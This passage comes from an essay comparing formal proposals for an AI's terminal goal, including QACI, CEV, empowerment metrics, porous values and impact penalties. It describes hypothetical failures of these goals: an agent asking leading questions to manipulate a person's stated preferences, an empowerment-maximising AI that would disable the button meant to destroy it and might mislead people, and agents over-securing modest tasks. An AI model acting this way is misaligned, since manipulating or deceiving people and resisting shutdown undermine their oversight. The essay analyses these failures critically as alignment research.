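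Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, does without the brain model. A file of data, the question, appears on somebody's computer, and some time later that person produces another file, the answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, build the definition up from basic set theory, roughly as follows:

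1. The AI considers possible universes, each of which unfolds by fixed laws from some starting state. To help it work out where it is, the designers give it two very large files of observations, one made before the question and one after. These might include its own code and a copy of Wikipedia.
2. It looks for the question $q$ in a possible state of the world $w$. To do this it needs two programs, $f$ to separate the file from everything else, $\tau$, and $g$ to put the two back together:

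$$f(w)=(q,\tau),\qquad g(q,\tau)=w$$

3. Simple and fast programs count for more, because a sufficiently contrived program could "find" any file anywhere.
4. It swaps in a different question $q'$ of the same length, which gives a changed world $w'=g(q',\tau)$.
5. It looks for the answer in the future of $w'$. A genuine answer carries a signature that people can compute and the AI cannot.
6. The first substitute question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The AI treats the answer as a piece of mathematics and picks the action that it expects to score highest.

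The answer can contain further questions, which the AI poses in the same way. A person with one day at a keyboard could therefore split a problem among thousands of hypothetical versions of herself, each of whom also has a day.

A long random file is easier to identify than a human being, because an exact duplicate is very unlikely to arise by chance. Somebody could copy the file on purpose, though, to make the AI consult the wrong person. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by choosing the matching states of the world that are closest in time. According to a comment in *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, which discusses the plans of Leake's organisation, even maximising diamonds would be a harder goal to define, because the designers would have to say what a diamond is in terms that hold under any change in physics. QACI only has to refer to data causally connected to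 a person, and the AI would make diamonds if that person wanted nothing else.

| Part | CEV | Brain model | QACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Everyone alive, by a method still to be found | The simplest models that fit recordings of one brain | A data file on one person's computer |
| Reading | A model of each mind | What the modelled person outputs | What the person writes |
| Extrapolating | More knowledge, better thinking, personal and social growth | Unlimited time and computing power | Further questions to hypothetical versions of the person |
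| Combining | A search for strong agreement | Left to the person | Left to the person |

Both formal proposals leave much less to define because they put one person in charge. She could decide that the AI should carry out CEV, but the mathematics doesn't require her to.

### Pointing to human history instead of human wishes

A goal can refer to humanity without consulting anyone's wishes. Sebastian Benthall suggested one in *Proposal*, after hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley. He wanted a formula that would stop an all-powerful machine from ending human history, and he left the problem of making the future good for later. He used logical depth, the time that an object's shortest program takes to produce it. Let $u$ be the universe at some future time and $h$ a record of humanity so far. $D(u)$ is the depth of that universe starting from nothing, and $D(u/h)$ is its depth for a computer that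 already has the record. Benthall proposed that the machine should maximise

$$\frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}$$

His idea was that biological and cultural evolution have already done a great deal of computation. A future that continues human history makes use of it, and a future full of paperclips throws it away. Unfortunately the formula rewards the wrong future. Suppose that two universes each take 1,000 steps to compute from nothing. The one that continues human history takes only 400 steps with the record, while the paperclip universe still takes 1,000 because the record is no help. The human future scores 0.4 and the paperclips score 1. Benthall noticed during the discussion that something was wrong, and after another failed attempt he arrived at

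$$D(u)-D(u/h)$$

which is the time that the record saves. The human future now scores 600 and the paperclips score nothing.

Commenters kept describing horrible futures that might score well. One imagined people enslaved as parts of a huge computer. Benthall replied that humanity would then be incidental to the calculation, so a record of humanity would hardly shorten it. Another asked why the machine wouldn't scan everybody's brain, store the scans on a well-guarded hard drive and kill the people. Benthall compared secure storage to freezing a patient until doctors find a cure, and thought it would still count as maintaining human existence.

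The hard drive is a worse problem than he allowed. Benthall himself wrote that, roughly speaking, having a record can't save more time than it would take to produce the record:

$$D(u)-D(u/h)<D(h)$$

The score therefore has a ceiling of about $D(h)$. A universe containing little besides a copy of the record comes close to that ceiling, because producing the copy takes $D(h)$ steps from nothing but very few for a computer that has the record. Keeping anyone alive then adds almost nothing to the score, as with Vidal and Delahaye's goal.

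A third commenter asked whether the formula could even rank a future in which he stubs his toe below one in which he doesn't. Benthall thought this irrelevant, since humanity survives despite stubbed toes. The commenter answered that to preserve humanity, the formula must rank a future with people above every alternative that a powerful machine could invent. If it can't compare two simple outcomes correctly, there is little reason to trust it to make that much larger comparison.

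Benthall's goal contains only the first of the four parts, locating humanity. It doesn't include finding out what people want, so it can't account for the fact that they would object to the hard drive.

### What behaviour leaves open

The obvious way to read people's preferences is to watch what they do, but this can't be enough on its own. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved as much in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so a machine that observes a person has to infer both what she wants and how competently she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what she wants as a reward function $R$, and her way of pursuing it as a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The machine sees only the behaviour $\pi$, and knows that

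$$p(R)=\pi$$

Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ satisfy this. When Fred reaches for box A, he may want the diamond and have a false belief about where it is. He may want box A for its own sake and be perfectly rational. He may want nothing and be acting on reflex. Or he may hate box A and always do whatever is worst by his own standards. Watching Fred for longer helps less than one would expect, because each of the odd explanations can be adjusted to fit anything he does. For example, he might at every moment want to do exactly what he is doing.

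A preference for simple explanations ought to get rid of these, but it doesn't. To describe Fred as perfectly rational, the machine can use the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever action he actually takes and 0 to every other. This description needs only his behaviour $\pi$ and a short piece of fixed code. And no explanation can be much shorter than $\pi$, since every correct explanation generates $\pi$. With $p_r$ as the perfectly rational planner, and $c$ and $c'$ as constants,

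$$K(p_r,R_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c\le K(p,R)+c+c'$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits. The absurd explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann think that the reasonable one is probably longer, because it also has to contain the information about which of Fred's actions are mistakes.

They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which it can't learn from observation alone. One might be that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. Humans rely on such assumptions to understand one another, and mostly agree on them. The theorem rules out goals that contain only an instruction to find the simplest explanation of human behaviour. It doesn't establish how many assumptions a better goal would need, and a fairly short list might be enough. The theorem also holds only up to a constant, so it doesn't show that the machine would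 choose the absurd explanation in every practical case.

CEV could draw on more than behaviour, because the AI may examine people's brains. In the case of Fred and Steve, this is how it discovers that Fred's stated reason for murder is a rationalisation. Brain data would make the AI's conclusions about what people want better informed, but those conclusions would still depend on assumptions. Somebody has to specify which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as error, because the neurons themselves don't show this.

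Christiano's and Leake's proposals make the assumption very simple by counting only what the person deliberately outputs at the end, so they don't have to infer her wants from her actions. But people are often wrong about themselves, like the men who explained why they had preferred a photograph they had rejected. The reply is that those men had a few seconds, whereas the person in the brain model has unlimited time and a computer on which she can study her own mind. This probably helps a lot with errors she can detect, but if she has a blind spot that survives any amount of study, it becomes part of the AI's goal.

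### Wants that the machine can change

An AI told to satisfy people's wants can do so by making their wants easier to satisfy. It might find it easier to persuade everyone that they want a quiet room than to give them an interesting life. This would leave its own goal of providing whatever people want unchanged, so an agent's usual reasons for protecting its goals don't prevent it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analyses the same problem in agents that learn their values from people as they go along. Suppose an agent will ask a woman whether she prefers gardens or car parks, then build what she asks for and score a point for each one it builds. It has the resources for two gardens or ten car parks. If she is equally likely to give either answer to a neutral question, asking one has an expected score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. A leading question that always gets the answer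 "car parks" scores 10, so the agent will ask the leading question.

Armstrong's remedy is an "indifferent" agent, which can't gain by influencing the answer. The designers could add four points if she chooses gardens and take away four if she chooses car parks, so that the agent expects six points either way. This removes the agent's reason to manipulate her, but also any reason to care whether she understood the question or whether someone else has manipulated her. The designers would have to give the agent other reasons to get the answer right.

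Another reply is to make the goal refer to people as they are before the AI starts acting. Arbital explains this with a pill that would make you want to murder children. It would be a bad mistake to think the pill is harmless because murder will be all right once you have taken it. The pill would change what you act on without changing what is right, just as a pill that makes you see seven apples on a table doesn't add an apple. On this view, "what you would want on reflection" refers to the result of extrapolating your actual present mind, and nothing the AI does to you afterwards can change that result. The brain model and QACI include this protection if the designers make the recordings or the question file before they switch the AI on.

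This deals with the crudest kind of manipulation, but a similar problem arises within the extrapolation, because the AI has to decide which arguments the extrapolated person hears. Some inputs might change her mind without giving her a reason to change it, such as Arbital's example of patterns of rotating spirals that could in effect hack a human brain. Arbital proposes letting people's own standards decide which arguments are valid. Yudkowsky adds that those standards must be the ones people have at the start. People can't choose a definition of wisdom by asking what they would choose if they were wiser, but they can ask what they would choose if they knew more, and then ask again with that knowledge. Someone who starts with bad standards might never arrive at better ones.

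The simulated person also has to be careful about what she looks at. If she inspects the world that the AI is shaping, the AI could try to arrange that world so that she chooses a goal that is easy to achieve. She avoids this risk if she takes no information from that world, but then it would be hard for her to learn from what actually happens.

Some people may not want their values extrapolated. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many people might not want further reflection to change those views. CEV counts only what people would want it to count, so it can't simply extrapolate their views anyway. But if it leaves their present views as they are, the mistakes in those views become part of the result.

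### Whose wants count

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, citing sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls other people rotten is comparing them with something better, and that idea came from a human mind. CEV extrapolates this judgement as well as the rottenness. A programmer who extrapolated only compassion and left out hatred would be relying on the same judgement, but applying it with less intelligence than CEV would.

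He concedes that this might not be enough, because perhaps only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to be kind, even on reflection. The other 80 per cent would protect themselves but might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent. Yudkowsky still refuses to write a bill of rights into the goal to prevent this. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that a programmer who fixes the outcome in advance has taken over the world. He would let programmers switch the AI off but not steer it. If the first result is unacceptable, he would allow them perhaps three attempts with different definitions. Choosing among three gives them about $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future.

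Yudkowsky argues for including everyone by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and they should then take that advice themselves. This is persuasive to people who already suspect they might be wrong, but a believer certain of his scripture has no reason to follow a rule just because his opponents could follow it too.

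A libertarian might object to any collective decision and prefer to give each person what that person alone would want. Yudkowsky answers that a collective procedure can hand power over to individuals, but an individual procedure has no way to revise itself, so the programmers would have to get its rules permanently right on the first attempt. The individual procedure also fails for infants, because a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become an adult human, and an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something very strange. One of his correspondents remained uncomfortable that a majority could coerce anyone. Yudkowsky granted that if the libertarian is right, then CEV is wrong, and said he wasn't sure enough to decide for everyone.

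All this matters much less if reflection makes people agree. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, and Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. These are reasons to hope that people's values would converge, though Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown they would. Yudkowsky accepts that the answer to "What does humanity want?" may be "nothing", and forbids the programmers to force an answer. He also suspects that people would want only emergency help from CEV, not a plan for their whole future. Nearly everyone might agree on such help even if they agreed on little else.

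Animals have no say in the first round. The extrapolated humans decide whether chimpanzees get a say in the next round, and if those humans did not care about chimpanzees, nothing in the goal would protect the chimpanzees.

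## A goal that refers to more than humans

A designer who doesn't want the fate of chimpanzees to depend on human wishes can give the AI a goal that refers to something broader than humans, such as everything that can feel, everything that acts on goals, or whatever is morally right. Humans then benefit as one case among many. Such a goal also appeals to people who want a short one, because it doesn't have to define a human being.

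### Sentient beings

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning beings that have experiences. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

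Sutskever argues that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about sentient life than one that cares about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too. Humans feel some empathy for animals, and he thinks this is because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, since that is most efficient. An AI that understood other minds through its own might come to care about them in the same way. If so, nobody would have to write a definition of sentience into the goal.

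Each step is uncertain. If the AI is not sentient, it has no feelings to extend to others. It is also possible to understand someone without caring about them, as when a good poker player models her opponent closely and still wants his money. Sutskever grants that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough.

Sutskever also described a puzzle that bears on how short a goal can be. Evolution could make people want good-smelling food by connecting a chemical sensor to the brain's reward system. But people also care a great deal about their social standing, which no sensor detects and the brain has to infer from many pieces of information. Sutskever considered whether the genome simply points to a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected this because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Evolution evidently produced a genome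 that can refer to a complicated concept, but he knows of no good hypothesis about how.

Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. He expected trillions of them and later quadrillions. With eight billion humans and one quadrillion AIs, one sentient being in 125,000 would be human. If the aim is for humans to keep some control over the future, caring about sentient life in general may be the wrong criterion.

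How bad this would be for people depends on what "care" means. If the AI looked after every existing being equally, a tiny share of a very large economy might be plenty for humans. An AI that maximised total welfare would instead make whichever beings produced the most welfare from a given amount of matter, and those would probably not be human. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even this goal single-mindedly. He thought capping the power of the most powerful AI would help, but wasn't sure how to do it.

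### What is morally right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and using its intelligence to work out what that is. This has an advantage over extrapolating what humanity wants, because the AI would still behave well if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be bad. For example, it would protect chimpanzees if they deserved protection, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

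The goal of doing what is morally right may refer to nothing, as in Tegmark's example of a goal about souls, because there may be no moral facts. Bostrom suggests giving the AI something else to do if that happens. The right action might also be terrible for people. If pleasure is the only good, perhaps the AI ought to turn everybody into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Bostrom therefore considers a weaker goal, in which the AI does what humanity would want on reflection but chooses only among morally permissible actions. This helps if morality permits more than one action, but not if the best action is the only permissible one.

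Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical without being instructed to. He starts by noting that even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is incomplete. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it leaves open what counts as "like it". Designers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn the rest of its goal.

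Petersen argues that a machine can learn a terminal goal by starting with a vague one and filling in the details so that its goals and beliefs fit together as well as possible. This is a reply to the objection that if the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was already its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and isn't learning. People seem to learn goals this way too. Scrooge may always have wanted to be happy, but he had to find out what happiness consisted of.

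Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering. The ethical part of the argument comes from what the machine would know about its own identity:

1. A rational agent wants its future selves to continue pursuing its goals. Petersen illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's Hortense, a version of Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag herself there. She looks less like one agent than like two at war.
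2. Software can split or copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that continues its goals.
3. The same is true looking backwards. The machine's designers are its predecessors, and it should fill in the details of its goal in the light of theirs. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everybody else's. Even a mad scientist who built the machine for revenge got many of her goals from other people.
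5. The machine must therefore make its goal cohere with the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The weakest step is the one from successors back to predecessors. A machine has reason to make its successors share its goals, because they can then achieve them, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A daughter may know exactly what her parents hoped for and still want something else. And two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do.

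Petersen estimates only about a 30 per cent probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also grants that if the designers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, the machine would have nothing left to learn, and people "would still be in serious trouble". Someone who wants a short, checkable goal would want exactly this kind. If Petersen is right, making a goal exact removes the vagueness that might have led the machine to consider anyone else.

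### Blending many simple goals

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, proposes starting a machine's learning from many simple goals that together point to a complex one. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving spot will swallow a metal ball, and it's unclear whether it was thinking of a fly or just a spot. If the frog also required the right warmth, smell and sound, it would be much clearer that it was after flies. Similarly, a machine rewarded only for seeing smiles might cover the universe in tiny smiley faces. Petersen would add rewards for laughter, whistling, contented sighs, ecstatic dancing, people's own reports of happiness, a lack of coercion and certain brain scans. The machine might then conclude that one thing underlies most of these signs, and pursue that.

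The result depends on how the machine trades the goals off against one another. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen invents scores for three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
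| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

With the same scores, Harvard wins under one set of weights and Columbia under the other. Petersen points out that each simple goal needs relatively few lines of code, but the description must also include the weights and any rules about how one goal limits another. Twenty goals form 190 pairs, so a separate rule for every pair could easily take more bits than the goals themselves.

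Petersen calls the choice of mixture the recipe problem, and thinks it is the most obvious challenge for his proposal. Cooks improve recipes by trial and error, but an error with a superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. A machine that can adjust its goals may also drift towards ones that are easy to satisfy, much as a person may stop wanting something they can't have.

This proposal still relies partly on humans. Laughter and whistling are signs of happiness in humans, but they don't help identify it in an octopus. A machine that cared about every sentient being would need a similar set of signs for each kind. Petersen's ethical version would start the machine with rewards and aversions that match people's considered moral judgements, and let it look for the theory that best unifies them. That theory might cover octopuses, but it would still be built from human judgements.

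### The choices of other civilisations' AIs

A designer who cannot define "human" or "right" could refer the AI to someone who may have defined them. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests making an AI follow the lead of superintelligences that other civilisations may have built. If a few of those superintelligences care about the species that create superintelligences, this goal may give humans some protection even though it never mentions them.

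An early version told the AI to copy the structures that alien superintelligences build. Approximate copying needs a measure of similarity, and a crude physical measure might rate a large man as closer to a cylinder of the same mass than to a small man. Bostrom's newer idea is to give the AI a "porous" value, which concerns a vast region but can be satisfied using hardly any of it. For example, the AI's goal might be for every alien superintelligence to make one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't make these cookies itself, but each alien superintelligence could make one with almost none of its resources.

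The two sides never communicate. Each predicts what the other wants and does its part because it expects the other to do the same. This is called acausal trade. The alien superintelligence provides a cookie and in return gets some influence over the AI here, which it might use to have the AI look after the local inhabitants.

Bostrom combines the porous value $U_2$ with an ordinary goal $U_1$. If $U_1$ is positive, the formula is, apart from a negligible term,

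$$U=U_1(1+\gamma U_2)$$

$U_2$ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie, and $\gamma$ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose that an attempt to give the AI good values instead produces a paperclip maximiser with $10^{11}$ galaxies. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, getting one per cent of the aliens to make cookies multiplies its utility by 1.001, so the AI would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or $10^8$, for this. If the aliens capture one per cent of those galaxies, one per cent of the aliens are friendly to humans, and human-friendly values have one per cent of the influence within that group, then people end up with a hundred galaxies. Bostrom's own figures are $10^9$ and a thousand, ten times what his formula implies, but a hundred galaxies would still be a generous amount.

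He offers the scheme only as a fallback, in case nobody works out in time how to make an AI carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. The scheme is less certain to serve people's interests because it relies on other superintelligences existing, on trade without communication, and on some of the traders being kind.

The goal also becomes longer when one tries to make it work. The AI needs an "agent detector" to find superintelligences in its world model. It should count only those that arose independently, or an alien could gain influence by copying itself. And the cookie must be something that a superintelligence could guess but a civilisation at our level could not, because such a civilisation couldn't offer the same benefits in return.

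Bostrom explains why using the human genome as the cookie would not limit the traders to AIs from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our genome. If the universe is large enough for others to have it, there are also young AIs that want each of almost all other genomes. An alien superintelligence could then make nearly any genome and expect some AI to want it, without having human-like origins itself.

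### The power of agents

An AI could also help people without knowing what they want, by making them more able to get whatever it is. An AI that kept its own options open might lock people out of the control room, so the options have to be theirs. Earlier researchers measured a person's "empowerment" by how much information her actions can carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace this with a measure based on goals, which also allows for people's mistakes. In a simplified form, with $C_g$ as the probability that a person would achieve goal $g$ if she had it, her power in bits is

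$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{2}$$

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals she chooses has three bits of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has zero bits, because squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. The AI considers all the goals she might have and never tries to learn which one she has.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

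To combine the power of several people, they use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a general form of it from a list of axioms. With a standard level of concern about inequality, it is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-I_h}$$

If two people have one bit each, $P=-\log_2(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=0$. If one of them loses her last bit, the sum is more than 1 and $P$ is negative, however powerful the other becomes. This protection isn't absolute, because in a larger group two other people could outweigh her loss by each going from one bit to more than two. Designers can raise the number of people needed to outweigh such a loss.

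Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, to make binding commitments and to avoid overwhelming people with options. They expect that it would usually let people pause it, but would usually disable any button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them less able to achieve their goals. Disabling the button and misleading people are serious objections to the goal itself, because many people would want to be able to destroy the machine and to know the truth, even if this lowered their score.

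**Is "agent" easier to define than "human"?** These formulas represent humans as a list of agents and a model of how each would behave if it had a given goal. Nothing in them refers to human biology. Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI already has the list and the model, and they acknowledge that deciding who counts as human is likely to become a problem.

A general definition of an agent could replace the list. Armstrong's test of whether something reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points is short, but it seems to include thermostats. Petersen notes that Nick Bostrom has values and Jupiter's Great Red Spot does not, while bees, amoebas and robot vacuum cleaners are unclear cases.

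These cases matter a great deal if the formula gives most weight to the least powerful. An amoeba with no bits adds 1 to the sum, and a person with ten bits adds about 0.001. The AI would gain more by giving the amoeba a seven-hundredth of a bit than by giving the person unlimited power, and there are far more amoebas than people. To prevent this, a designer could count something as an agent only if it has language, long-term plans or a sense of its own future. Each requirement needs a definition and makes the class of agents more like the class of humans.

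Heitzig and Potham's formula also assumes a fixed list of agents. Every new agent adds to the sum and so lowers $P$, even if its life is excellent. An AI that updated the list as agents came and went would have a reason to prevent births.

### Is favouring humans arbitrary?

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* contains seven short fictional memoirs about how things might go if humans somehow came to serve ants. The humans have to do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. In one memoir they build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start dying. In another they breed anteaters on vast farms for the satisfaction of killing them. In others they know about a deadly fungus but can only give the ants information or take actions that the ants could recognise, and ants cannot understand an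 antifungal.

The sixth memoir describes laboratories covering Mars as far as the eye can see and humans spreading through the galaxy, all to protect the ants on Earth, who don't know what a planet is. In the seventh, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster.

Conitzer mainly argues that ants could not usefully instruct beings so far beyond them, and that people may be in the same position with a superintelligence. He takes no side on whether AI should serve people at all, but the sixth memoir makes partiality toward one species look strange by showing a whole universe working for it. Conitzer warns that sympathy for the humans in the story, who stand for AIs, may mislead readers. A galaxy of AIs working for people is not sad if the AIs feel nothing, but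 if they do feel, someone has to explain why their interests count for less.

Critics of such partiality call it speciesism and compare it to racism, since species seems no more relevant than skin colour to whether a being's pain matters. The usual defence appeals to relationships. A father may save his own child before a stranger's without believing that his child is objectively more important, and perhaps people may favour humanity in a similar way. This defence doesn't obviously apply to an AI, which has no family ties to humans. But an AI can act on people's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client. A lawyer's partiality is acceptable largely because the other party also has a lawyer and there is a judge. An AI with permanent control over the future would face no opposing lawyer or judge, and nobody would speak for animals and future minds.

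A goal that guarantees people can live good lives is much easier to defend than one that reserves everything for them. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that even if morality favoured filling the universe with pleasure, people could keep the Milky Way. That would be one galaxy out of perhaps a hundred billion, so the moral loss would be a tiny fraction of the total. His paper on porous values makes a related case for mixing several values in one utility function. Many human values need only limited resources, so giving them some weight may matter more than giving other values none.

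A strict impartialist could object even to the one galaxy. Conitzer asks what people would do if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with "a society of lizards of a particular kind". Anyone who refuses is either putting humans ahead of morality or doubting that the machine has got morality right. That doubt seems reasonable, because nobody could check the machine's reasoning. It also gives even an impartial designer a reason to mention humans, since a separate clause would still protect them if her definition of sentience wrongly left them out.

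### Whether a wider reference saves bits

A class can have a much shorter description than its members. For example, "all sequences of a million coin tosses" is far shorter than a description of almost any one of those sequences. "Sentient being" might likewise have a short definition even if "human being" does not. It would if a short formula, such as one for integrated information, correctly identified everything that feels, but nobody knows whether any short formula does.

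Even with a correct definition, the AI would still have to know what is good for the beings it identified. This might add little difficulty if only pleasure matters, but if preferences matter, the AI has to find out what people, bats and computer programs each want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences applies to any agent that makes mistakes, so including more kinds of beings makes this part of the problem larger.

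The goal "do what is right" takes more information to specify than its length suggests. Writing out a moral theory would specify it directly, but Yudkowsky's argument about the complexity of value applies to that approach. The alternative is to define "right" as whatever people mean by it, which makes the goal refer to humans. A moral realist may hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover the moral facts. The goal would still have to specify that the AI should look for morality and not, say, the standard for correct heaps held by Yudkowsky's fictional Pebblesorters, which also has objective answers.

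The formula for "agent" is short, but much of the information is in the list of agents, the models of their behaviour and the rule that excludes amoebas. Of the wider references, only a reference to sentience has much chance of being shorter than a reference to humans, and only if consciousness follows a simple law.

The designers would want to test any definition they chose on cases they were sure about, and they are surest about human beings. They would reject a theory of sentience that excluded sleeping people or newborn babies. Facts about humans would therefore determine which goal the machine got, even if the goal never mentioned humans.

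## A small goal whose reach is limited

Hollerith argues for a compact goal from the premise that a powerful agent's terminal values will shape everything that comes after it. A designer can try to build an agent for which that premise is false. If an agent wants a hundred paperclips and otherwise leaves the world alone, it hardly matters that its goal omits friendship, health and everything else on Frankena's list.

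Giving an agent a modest task doesn't limit its reach. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if a hundred paperclips exist tomorrow and 0 if they don't. It makes the paperclips, counts them, and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It would still prefer to be 99.9 per cent sure, so it has a reason to count again, buy better cameras, and guard the paperclips against thieves. Nothing in its goal makes any of these precautions excessive. The goal therefore has to include something about the rest of the world, which is difficult to do without listing everything that people care about.

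### Penalising impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose subtracting a penalty from the agent's ordinary goal:

$$U=u-\mu R$$

Here $u$ is the task, $R$ measures the agent's impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. The task needs an upper limit that the agent can easily approach, so that extra success can never outweigh the penalty for a large impact. Suppose $\mu$ is 10, making the paperclips quietly has an impact of 0.001, and seizing the neighbourhood to protect them has an impact of 0.5. The quiet plan scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the seizure scores at most 1 − 5 = −4.

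The agent measures its impact against a world in which nobody ever turned it on. The designers make that comparison definite by sending the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The agent can then estimate what the world would probably be like given that the signal arrives ($X$) and given that it doesn't ($\neg X$).

Taken literally, everything it does has an enormous impact, because a puff of warm air from its cooling fan will eventually change the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by describing the world coarsely, with a long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

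$$R=\max_{w}\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|$$

Suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai stock exchange closes up or down. If the chance of a rise is 50 per cent without the agent and 51 per cent with it, $R$ is 0.01. If the agent takes control of the exchange and makes a rise certain, $R$ is 0.5. Consequences that nobody could have predicted don't count. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and this decides the result. The AI's impact is still low, because the apricots were as likely to help one candidate as the other.

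Armstrong and Levinstein expect that restraining a superintelligence would take millions or even billions of variables, so this goal is short only if some brief program can pick them. One wrong clause can ruin an ordinary long goal, but this list tolerates mistakes, so its length does much less harm. The Shanghai variable, for example, could be defined as the signal on a certain wire. If the exchange closed and the wire carried only noise, the variable would still help to tell some worlds from others. Even a thousand useless variables in a billion would make little difference.

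None of the variables has to mention humans, but the designers choose them to prevent changes that matter to people. They rely on the list being so varied that no agent could take over the world without disturbing it. That is plausible, but it is much less plausible that poisoning one village would disturb the list, since it would hardly affect a variable like the air pressure in Dhaka. Another version of the penalty takes a large set of utility functions and checks that learning whether the agent was on makes little difference to any of them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing a set likely to include the utility functions that humans have, which would protect the village better and would make the goal refer to humans again.

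The penalty shown above can also miss a large effect. With a billion variables, any exact combination of values is extremely improbable. Suppose that the world would end up in one of a million equally likely states without the agent, and in one of a million completely different states with it. No single probability changes by more than one in a million, so $R$ is almost zero even though the agent has changed everything. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would catch this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that other versions of the formula could work. But the case is a good example of the loopholes they worry about, since a powerful agent would be searching for one.

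### Getting useful work from a low-impact agent

An agent that makes no difference to anything is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to fix this by starting with a very large $\mu$ and lowering it until the agent does something. The designers might lower $\mu$ a million times without any result and then, at the next step, go straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting. Even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

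They prefer to exempt the effect that the designers want. If the agent's work consists of sending a message $O$, both probabilities can take the message as given:

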